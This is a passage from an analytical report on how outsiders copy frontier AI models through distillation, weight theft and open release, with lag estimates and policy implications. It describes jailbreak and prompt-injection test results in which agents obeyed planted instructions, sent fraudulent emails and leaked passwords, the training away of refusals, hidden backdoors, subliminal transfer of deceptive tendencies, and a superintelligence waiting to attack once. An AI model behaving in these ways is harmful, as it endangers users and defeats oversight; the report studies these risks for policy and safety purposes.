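Further pre-training takes far more computing but can add broad knowledge or new kinds of input. Moonshot AI made the model described in *Kimi K2.5* by training its earlier Kimi K2 base on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. At 32 billion active weights, that comes to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for the whole model. An outsider with the same base and enough chips could have done the second half of the training without doing the first.

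A developer can also apply more reinforcement learning. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An older base can therefore still have a lot of unused potential. But the returns diminish. Over more than 30 million attempts, Inkling's reasoning scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the training:

score ≈ a + b log C

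where C is the amount of reinforcement learning and a and b are constants. Each doubling of C adds the same number of points, so each gain costs twice as much as the one before.

Finally, a downloaded model can serve as a teacher for on-policy distillation, since the developer can see the probability it assigns to every token. Model families such as Qwen come in several sizes, so a developer can choose a closely related teacher and student.

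### How far open models trail

Epoch AI compares models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Mozilla, the gap was 5 points on 1 September.

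Raschka (2026) gives the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index. For each open model, he counts the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first such model to match or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

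A lag of this kind measures how long ago closed models first reached the performance that outsiders can download today. Outsiders may have to wait longer than that for an open model as good as today's best closed one.

Extending a trend line from a single index is also unreliable. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, did so half-jokingly in June and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had already cast doubt on the projection by noting that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

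Public benchmarks probably make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions, or on tasks chosen to resemble them. The analysis suggests, more speculatively, that the gap is even wider in real work, because the large developers of closed models have more business customers and learn from their feedback.

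Amazon's own tests gave a similar result. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 percent (Amazon, 2026). On private tasks from Amazon's businesses, Kimi scored 58.6 percent and Opus 85.3 percent. Amazon has an interest in showing that its own model, Ergo, does well on these tasks, but that doesn't explain why the order of two other companies' models reversed. Kimi could still trail closed models by only a modest amount of time, since it beat GPT-5.5, a leading closed model from April, on the private tasks.

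Other errors can make Chinese models look further behind than they are. People who run private tests often use third-party hosts for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores.

The gap also varies by skill. In tests of models' ability to attack computer systems, the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open models through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

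| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, LessWrong analysis | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, LessWrong analysis | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyberattack skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyberattack skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
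| General index, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |

If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, as the previous section estimated, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in effective compute and a nine-month lag to a factor of nearly 8. All of these lags count from the public release of closed models, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true gap larger.

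### From ChatBIT to American products

The first case to draw wide attention to this route now looks somewhat dated. In June 2024, six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which are part of the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and decision-making. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had developed in 2023, on about 100,000 military dialogues.

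Nobody published the cost, but it must have been tiny. If the dialogues averaged 1,000 tokens and the model was trained on them three times over, training took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly $50 of computing at the prices used above. Pre-training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would have cost about $175,000.

Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said it had not authorised the project, but it could not take its model back. The episode shows that a licence does little to restrain a determined user, but it is weak evidence of a military gain. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. It is also unclear whether the army ever used ChatBIT. A Chinese military laboratory would now have better domestic models to start from.

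By 2026 much of the borrowing was from Chinese developers. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report that the share of new fine-tuned versions of open models based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent by February 2026. Sequoia thinks most American AI startups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight ones. That ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covers only OpenRouter's traffic.

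American companies also sell products built on these weights. In December 2025, Thinking Machines added Moonshot's Kimi K2 to Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In March 2026, the coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model. Based on Epoch's estimate of K2.5's training compute, the base that Cursor got free would have cost about $10 million to $20 million to train. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several such launches by prominent American developers.

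Price is one attraction of open weights. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, calculated from the developers' list prices.

### Second-hand distillation

If a developer copies abilities from a closed model and then publishes the weights of its own model, others can lawfully obtain those abilities. This is second-hand distillation, and Inkling may be an example.

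Thinking Machines did its own pre-training for Inkling, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on text generated by several open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic and the US agencies accuse Moonshot, among other companies, of distilling American models. If they are right, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 may have originally come from American closed models.

How much came that way is unknown, because nobody outside Moonshot knows which of K2.5's skills depended on Claude's answers. Moonshot may have collected some of those answers too late to use them in K2.5, which it released in January 2026, a month before Anthropic made its accusation. Thinking Machines also says that this first fine-tuning took a small fraction of its post-training compute and that most of that compute went to reinforcement learning.

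| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7 | 29.4 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6 | 76.8 | 95.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8 | 51.3 | 84.6 |

Inkling roughly matches K2.5 on three of these tests and beats it on Terminal-Bench, which measures work at a computer's command line. But K2.5 was nearly six months old by then, and Moonshot had already released a better model. Building on released models adds a delay at each step, because a developer can't begin until someone else has trained and published a model.

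K2.5's licence allows Thinking Machines to train on text the model generates, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would generally forbid this for their own models. Sequoia complains that American developers who obey the rules must learn from Chinese models that may have learned from American ones. It proposes that the leading companies sell training rights to vetted firms in allied countries, perhaps for models some way behind the frontier.

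Blocking only some distillers is less useful for excluding outsiders when a single one that gets through can release its model's weights for the rest to build on. A company can search its records for false accounts, but that search won't find developers who copied its model second-hand, because they never had an account.

### Who still publishes

The supply of open models depends on a small number of companies, and several of them have changed course.

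| Developer | Earlier position | What it did in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg championed open release in a 2024 essay | Offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026; an open-weight version was available by December |
| OpenAI | Had kept its leading models closed for years | Published gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its strongest models closed |
| Baidu | Committed to closed models | Published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success |
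| Alibaba | Published most Qwen models | Kept some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind an API |
| Amazon | Sold access to its main models | Published Ergo in December 2026 |
| Moonshot | Published its main models | Continued with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |

Epoch AI concludes that the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on which companies choose to release their weights. Companies' reasons for doing so are often commercial. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, which a good free model helps advertise, and Amazon rents out computers that customers can use to run Ergo. A company that is behind also gives up less by releasing its weights, and might decide to keep them private if it took the lead.

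Governments can intervene too. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released, but had not announced a final policy. Mozilla writes that Washington debated banning open models in summer 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risks reportedly excludes open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

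Americans who depend on Kimi or Qwen are therefore in somewhat the same position as Chinese companies that depend on Claude. Unlike API customers, they can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they have no right to the next version.

### If a regime stopped new releases

A consolidation regime would almost certainly ban the publication of frontier weights, since a single release would undo the exclusion of other developers. It could enforce the ban on its own authorised projects, but it could not recall models already released, because thousands of people may hold copies on disks that no inspector knows about. AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing dangerous models "persistent and irreversible" for this reason.

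The last models released before the ban would set a permanent minimum capability for every outsider with the chips to run them. Each month of delay in setting up the regime would raise that minimum.

From then on, the published models would fall further behind. Suppose they start three months behind the frontier, a gap of about a factor of 2 in effective compute. The table shows how that gap would grow if nobody improved the models, first at the present rate of progress and then at a slower rate that a cautious regime might choose.

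| Yearly growth at the frontier | At the ban | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 2 | 30 | 440 |
| 3-fold | 2 | 6 | 18 |

A regime that slowed its own work for safety would therefore give outsiders more time to catch up. GLM-5.3 shows that post-training alone can improve an existing base model, and outsiders could keep sharing their improvements with one another. With enough unmonitored chips, they could also do more pre-training.

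Downloads could also weaken the rules on chips. If inspectors forbade any training run above 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could download Inkling, which has already been trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and train it with another 10²⁵ without breaking the limit. A rule that counted all the compute used to train a model, including the model it was built on, would close this gap in principle, but inspectors would have to know which model the developer had started from.

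A model's age matters most to an outsider that wants to compete. A company whose product runs on a two-year-old model will lose customers to better products, although Sequoia notes that the product itself won't break. The model's knowledge of recent events and software will go out of date, though web search can partly correct this.

Other uses require only an absolute level of ability. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis has access to a far stronger Claude but still uses a small Qwen model for some programming, because the small model suits closely supervised work. A model that can help plan a chemical attack will be just as capable of it in five years. Hacking skill may lose some value as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but many systems go unpatched for a long time. Old weights also cost less to run as chips improve. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a home computer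 reached the level of the frontier within a year.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of open release make arguments that the designers of a regime would have to answer. AISI, which also warns of the risks, says that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a special task, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also requires direct access to weights. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Open models also limit what closed companies can charge, because dissatisfied customers can switch to them. That protection would matter more under a regime with one authorised supplier.

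Open weights let researchers examine a model far more closely than API customers can, but Sequoia points out that researchers still cannot rule out a hidden backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Published training data would help, but the leading open-weight developers rarely provide it.

The two sides disagree most sharply about security. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and he argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, publicly reconsidered his position in *Was I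 wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest systems before attackers get equivalents without the same safeguards. A regime could make that period longer and more predictable by approving each model for publication only after a fixed delay and a test for dangerous skills. A model that failed the test might have to stay closed for good. Hospitals, small companies and researchers would keep most of the benefits of open weights, but so would excluded developers, who would get a better starting point with every release.

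## How close copying brings an outsider, and how safe the copy is

The three shortcuts give critics of a consolidation regime an argument against it, which has four premises:

1. Outsiders can copy frontier models whatever the rules say.
2. A copy close to the frontier is dangerous enough to matter.
3. Copies are less safe than the originals.
4. Copying lets outsiders go further than the model they copied.

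If all four premises are true, a regime would hold back its own careful developers and leave the lead to careless ones. The regime's supporters don't have to refute every premise. If copies always arrive late, for example, the authorised project can use the delay to prepare defences, even against unsafe copies.

There is good evidence that outsiders can copy. Chinese papers and patents reviewed by Reuters, in a report published by AsiaOne, describe training on American models' answers, and anyone can download open weights. Weight theft is less certain, since nobody has confirmed a case at a leading American developer. It is harder to tell how far behind the leader a copy arrives.

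### A simple model of the lag

A distiller can't begin until it can send questions to the model. It then has to collect answers and train on them, so it trails the leader by at least

lag = w + g + r

where w is the time for which the leader withholds the model, g the time to gather the data and r the time to train.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, or about six weeks. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run. Collecting data for six weeks and then training for three months would put a copier roughly four and a half months behind the leader, if the leader sells its model as soon as it is ready. The copier could shorten this lag by collecting data during training, especially as most distilled data enters late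 in training.

Compute sets a second limit. On the trend described earlier, the leader's effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods trails by the time the leader takes to grow tenfold:

12 × ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 10 months

If distillation makes the outsider's compute go three to six times as far, the gap shrinks to between two and five months. The outsider faces both limits, so the longer one determines its lag. In this example, copying would cut the lag from ten months to about five.

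Measured lags mostly fall in or near that range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. This agreement only weakly supports the model, because the model's inputs are rough and companies that copied only published ideas would lag too.

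How close a model appears to the frontier also depends on the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included private ones. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78.

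### Four cases

When the leader sells its best model to anyone through a public API, w is close to zero and the outsider stays about five months behind. The outsider can start gathering data almost at once, as MiniMax did when it quickly switched to a new Claude model. If the leader used the model internally for two months before release, w would grow by two months.

Suppose the leader keeps each new model internal for a year before selling access. A distilled copy would then arrive about sixteen and a half months late, while the outsider could reach the same level with its own compute in ten months. It would do better to train its own model and buy answers from the leader's only for particular skills. The one-year delay therefore adds only about five months to this outsider's lag. Lambert, in Interconnects, doubts that any leading company will give up selling API access, though he thinks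 companies would restrict their models to their own products if distillation became an extreme risk.

Withholding a model also makes stealing it more attractive. Lohn (2026) testified to a US commission on China that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what it can do. He added that the leading AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which a thief would also want.

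Suppose a thief steals the leader's best model once, and tight security then prevents any further theft. The thief has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both sides keep improving at the usual rate. If the stolen model's effective compute is set to 1, the leader's newest model has an effective compute of 15ᵗ after t years. The thief can add its own training to the stolen model, which brings it to at most about 1 + 0.1 × 15ᵗ.

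| Time since the theft | Leader's effective compute | Thief's effective compute | Thief's lag | Lag if it only runs the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 15 | 2.5 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 225 | 23.5 | 10 months | 24 months |

After two years the thief is ten months behind, the same gap it would have had without the theft, given its compute. The calculation overstates the benefit of the theft, since further training on an old model rarely adds its full value. It also assumes only one theft, because a second would reset the gap to zero.

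A leader might stop training stronger models to work on safety when outsiders already have a copy of its best one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's lag matters less in this case than how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and help from American models.

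During a pause the leader produces no better answers to copy. Once an outsider has matched the paused model, it has to make further progress mostly by its own work. How soon it could take the lead depends on what it holds:

- An outsider with the stolen weights could pass the leader with its first successful round of further training.
- An outsider with no copy and a tenth of the leader's compute would need about ten months to catch up if its effective compute kept growing fifteenfold a year.
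- If chip controls and the loss of the leader's ideas cut that growth to threefold a year, the same outsider would need about 25 months.

A distiller would fall in between. A leader planning to pause should therefore care more about whether anyone else has its weights than about how large its lead is when it pauses. It could also keep building data centres during the pause, which would help it recover the lead later.

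### Is a near copy dangerous enough?

A model can come close to the frontier on general tests and remain well behind on a dangerous skill, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's release, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. According to SCSP, K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index of general capability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163.

Less than a week after the headline, the British and American government testing bodies published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test had 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the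 best American models.

But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

The simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder. The testers concluded that K3, if given initial access, could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. The premise is therefore true for some targets even when the copy is clearly worse than the original. For well-defended targets, a few months' lag may still determine whether an attack succeeds.

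### Can a student pass its teacher?

In Interconnects, Lambert cites Claude Sonnet overtaking its teacher, Claude Opus, to reject the claim that distilled Chinese models could never pass the American frontier. He still considers it unlikely that they will, and thinks much depends on when each company releases its models. The comparison overstates an outsider's chances because Anthropic trained both models, could use unreleased versions of Opus as teachers, and had frontier-scale compute for the rest of Sonnet's training.

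Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios built from vulnerabilities his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. The vulnerabilities were not public, so Z.ai could hardly have trained GLM 5.1 on the answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly beat Opus too.

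The test is evidence against the claim in a White House memorandum, published the day before, that models from unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. But the test used only ten scenarios, and nobody has proved how much either Chinese model learned from Opus. Opus may also have lost points by refusing to help, a problem that UK AISI and CAISI avoided by switching off the American models' safeguards.

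A student can beat its teacher on some skills because the copier can discard the teacher's wrong answers, learn from several companies' models, and then train the student further on the tasks the copier cares about.

A model that passes one of its teachers can still trail the leading models. By the time Lebovic published his results in April, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, and both beat GLM 5.1 on his test. By SCSP's rough reading of Epoch's index, the American lead over Chinese developers was about 26 points in September 2023, fell to 3 in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, and grew to 9 by November 2025. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier during that period was American.

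An outsider could take and keep the lead only by improving faster than the leader through its own work. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute can do this. Having little compute pushes them to find efficient ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing ideas takes compute, some of the best ideas help more at larger scale, and the leaders can hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

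### A stolen model that does research

The strongest case for overtaking the leader involves stealing a model that can do AI research, because the thief would gain research labor as well as a product. Banerjee imagines an unreleased OpenAI model that makes the company's research five times as fast, and argues that a country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much and leapfrog the leader far more easily.

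*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, describes such a theft. An American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. OpenBrain keeps the model internal, but China steals the weights in February 2027. The Chinese project, DeepCent, has about half of OpenBrain's compute and poorer chips, but the stolen model helps its engineers fix much of the inefficiency within a month or so. By then OpenBrain has used thousands of copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3, which quadruples the normal pace.

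The earlier figure of threefold improvement in methods per year shows what the theft would be worth. Research at three times the normal pace would improve methods 27-fold (3³) in a year, and research at four times the pace would improve them 81-fold (3⁴).

| | Thief's methods after a year | Leader's methods after a year | Gap that opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 3 times better | 81 times better | 27-fold |
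| Theft of Agent-2 | 27 times better | 81 times better | 3-fold |

The thief still falls behind, but much more slowly. Even this probably overstates how well it would keep up, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer artificial researchers and fewer experiments. Epoch AI expects the same effect to favour the leaders, who could pull further ahead even if the ratio of compute stayed fixed. In April 2026 it thought the gains from AI-run research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

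Banerjee's leapfrog becomes plausible if the leader cannot or will not use its own model fully, most obviously during a pause. If the leader stopped all research, the thief would still improve its methods 27-fold, but the leader would not make its own 81-fold improvement.

The scenario also assumes that the leader soon prevents further thefts. OpenBrain closes most of its high-speed connections, so copying the ten-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months. Critics of this assumption expect China to steal a later model as well. They argue that developers may get more of their results from reinforcement learning on smaller models, which would make smaller files, and that thieves may learn to compress those files further. A thief might also distil out only what reinforcement learning had added. These objections are reasonable, and they matter because each new theft would bring the thief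 level with the leader again.

### If distillation stopped

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks that ending distillation would be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese developers. He visited most of the leading ones in 2026 and became convinced that they distil mainly because they lack good data. One research team told his group that the local data suppliers it had tried were poor. Xu expects China's small data industry to grow if there is demand, since it needs little capital and no difficult technology.

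In his account, independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Later evidence weakens that distinction, because Alibaba apparently still found Claude's answers worth collecting. SCSP reports that the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba involved at least 28.8 million exchanges, more than twice as many as MiniMax's.

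Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* gives distillation far more weight, stating that Chinese developers have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. Both accounts could be partly right. In the lag model, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute goes from five months behind to ten when distillation stops. The setback Xu describes would be temporary if expert-written data could replace most of what the leader's answers had provided, but the outsider would have to pay for that data and wait for an industry to develop that can supply it. If the answers mainly saved compute, the longer lag would last as long as the chip shortage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months as chip controls and action against distillation tighten.

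Xu also suggests that tolerating some distillation could help keep a competitor behind, because a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. The hacking results above show that this is not always true. Xu himself adds, though, that the people who build the student can still end up ahead.

### Three kinds of outsider

These shortcuts help some outsiders much more than others, depending on how many chips they have and what they want a model for.

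| Outsider | Distillation | Weight theft | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state with large clusters | A domestic model some months behind, while the leader sells access | Unreleased models, secret military use and perhaps faster research | A base to retrain on classified data |
| Mid-sized company | Cheap post-training data for a base it already has | Little that it could safely sell | Most of a product |
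| Small illicit group | One skill added to a small model | A frontier model for small-scale use, if someone else leaks it | A capable model that it can change as it likes |

Of the three outsiders, only a rival state could make full use of a stolen model. It has intelligence services that might steal the weights, and enough chips to run many copies and train a successor. It is also the most likely to have a serious research programme that the model could speed up.

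For a mid-sized company, the cheapest approach is to combine published weights with distillation, according to people in the Chinese industry quoted in the newsletter AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier, and other companies make up the remaining gap through post-training once they can get the right inputs. A company that works this way can sell a good product without paying for a frontier pre-training run, but it depends on DeepSeek to publish the next base model.

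A small group can download a published model. It has little reason to attempt a theft that would be hard even for an intelligence agency, and it gains less from distillation because the teacher should refuse its most dangerous questions. In Lebovic's test, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop when compressed, regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some of the hacking scenarios. A criminal may need only one skill, so the model could be useful even though it was not a general replacement for Opus. Defences against distillation and theft would affect this group mainly by delaying the models that others publish.

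### What happens to the safeguards

Developers build some safeguards into a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as classifiers on the developer's servers that screen questions and answers, and staff who close suspicious accounts. None of the three shortcuts copies these outside safeguards.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 announcement that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It offered no test results, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A student model learns what is in its training data, and a company that collects millions of answers about programming will collect few refusals to help with biological weapons. The student could still refuse such requests if its base model already did, or if the company trained it to.

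There is little direct evidence on whether distillation usually weakens safeguards. The Shanghai team that imitated o1 got mixed safety scores after distillation, but it trained only on mathematical examples, so its result is weak evidence about distillation in general.

Tests of finished Chinese models give worse results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, and in simulations some sent fraudulent emails or passed on users' passwords.

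CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to announce that American AI dominates, but the difference is too large to dismiss as presentation. The results do not show that distillation caused the difference, because DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to distil a well-protected teacher into a base model and measure the base model's refusals before and after.

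In later tests, UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. These results also don't show whether copying made the safeguards weak, because Moonshot could have added stronger refusals whatever data it had trained on.

A copy's behaviour also reflects what the copier wants. DeepSeek had asked Claude for politically safe answers, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. A distiller can therefore copy a model's skills while teaching the student different values.

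Stolen and published weights come with the original model's trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Banerjee lists this among the reasons to steal a model, though he gives no figures. Removing refusals probably takes very little computing, because other changes in behaviour, such as the fine-tuning behind ChatBIT, take little, and because the model does not have to learn any new science.

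In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain sells a model, Agent-3-mini, that resists jailbreaks so well that terrorists get little use out of it while it stays on the company's servers. OpenBrain removed biological weapons data before training the model, but an outside tester who can fine-tune it on such data gets detailed instructions that even amateurs could follow. Real safeguards that depend on the owner's control of the model also stop working once someone else has the weights.

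### Traits that nobody meant to copy

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in its training data in any obvious form, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too.

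In the original experiments, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model, and other researchers later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. It generally required the teacher and the student to share a base model or start from closely matched weights. If a Chinese developer trains its own base model on Claude's answers, that model is therefore unlikely to inherit Claude's hidden traits this way. The risk is greater for a thief who uses one version of a stolen model to train another, or for a company that distils one descendant of an open model into another.

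Even that may overstate the danger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a copier that retrains all the weights might avoid the problem. OpenAI does not describe how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the explanation applies to its models.

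Subliminal learning makes it harder to certify a copy as safe. If the teacher tended to deceive its users, a copier could filter every deceptive answer out of the training data and still pass the tendency on to the student. The copier would have to test the finished student as well as clean the data.

### New risks and repeated ones

Whether a copy creates a new risk depends on what its holder could already do. If a company distils coding skills from Claude and ends up with a model no better than one it could have downloaded, the risk is much the same as before. A copy creates a new risk if it gives people an ability they could not get before, or if it removes a model's safeguards for the first time.

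Stolen weights can therefore lose much of their value within a few months. Mythos Preview's weights, for example, would have become much less valuable to a thief once a comparable open-weight model appeared five months later. Aschenbrenner drew a similar distinction in Situational Awareness (2024). He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, but that it would matter if someone stole a future system able to match people at most work.

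Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds a second distinction, between harms a society can learn from and harms it cannot. Criminals might use open models for hacking and cause billions of dollars of damage, but people would notice and respond, perhaps by banning open weights. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, might wait until it was ready and attack only once. On this view, a regime can tolerate copies that lead to the first kind of harm and correct its rules later, but it has to prevent copies that could lead to the second.

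The distinction is useful, but it makes repeated risks sound more manageable than some of them are, because the number of holders matters too. Suppose that each independent holder of a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10 percent for ten holders and 63 percent for a hundred. The hundredth copy gives nobody a new ability in the sense used above, but it still adds to the danger. For an ability of that kind, a regime would have reason to keep limiting copies even after the first few outsiders had one.
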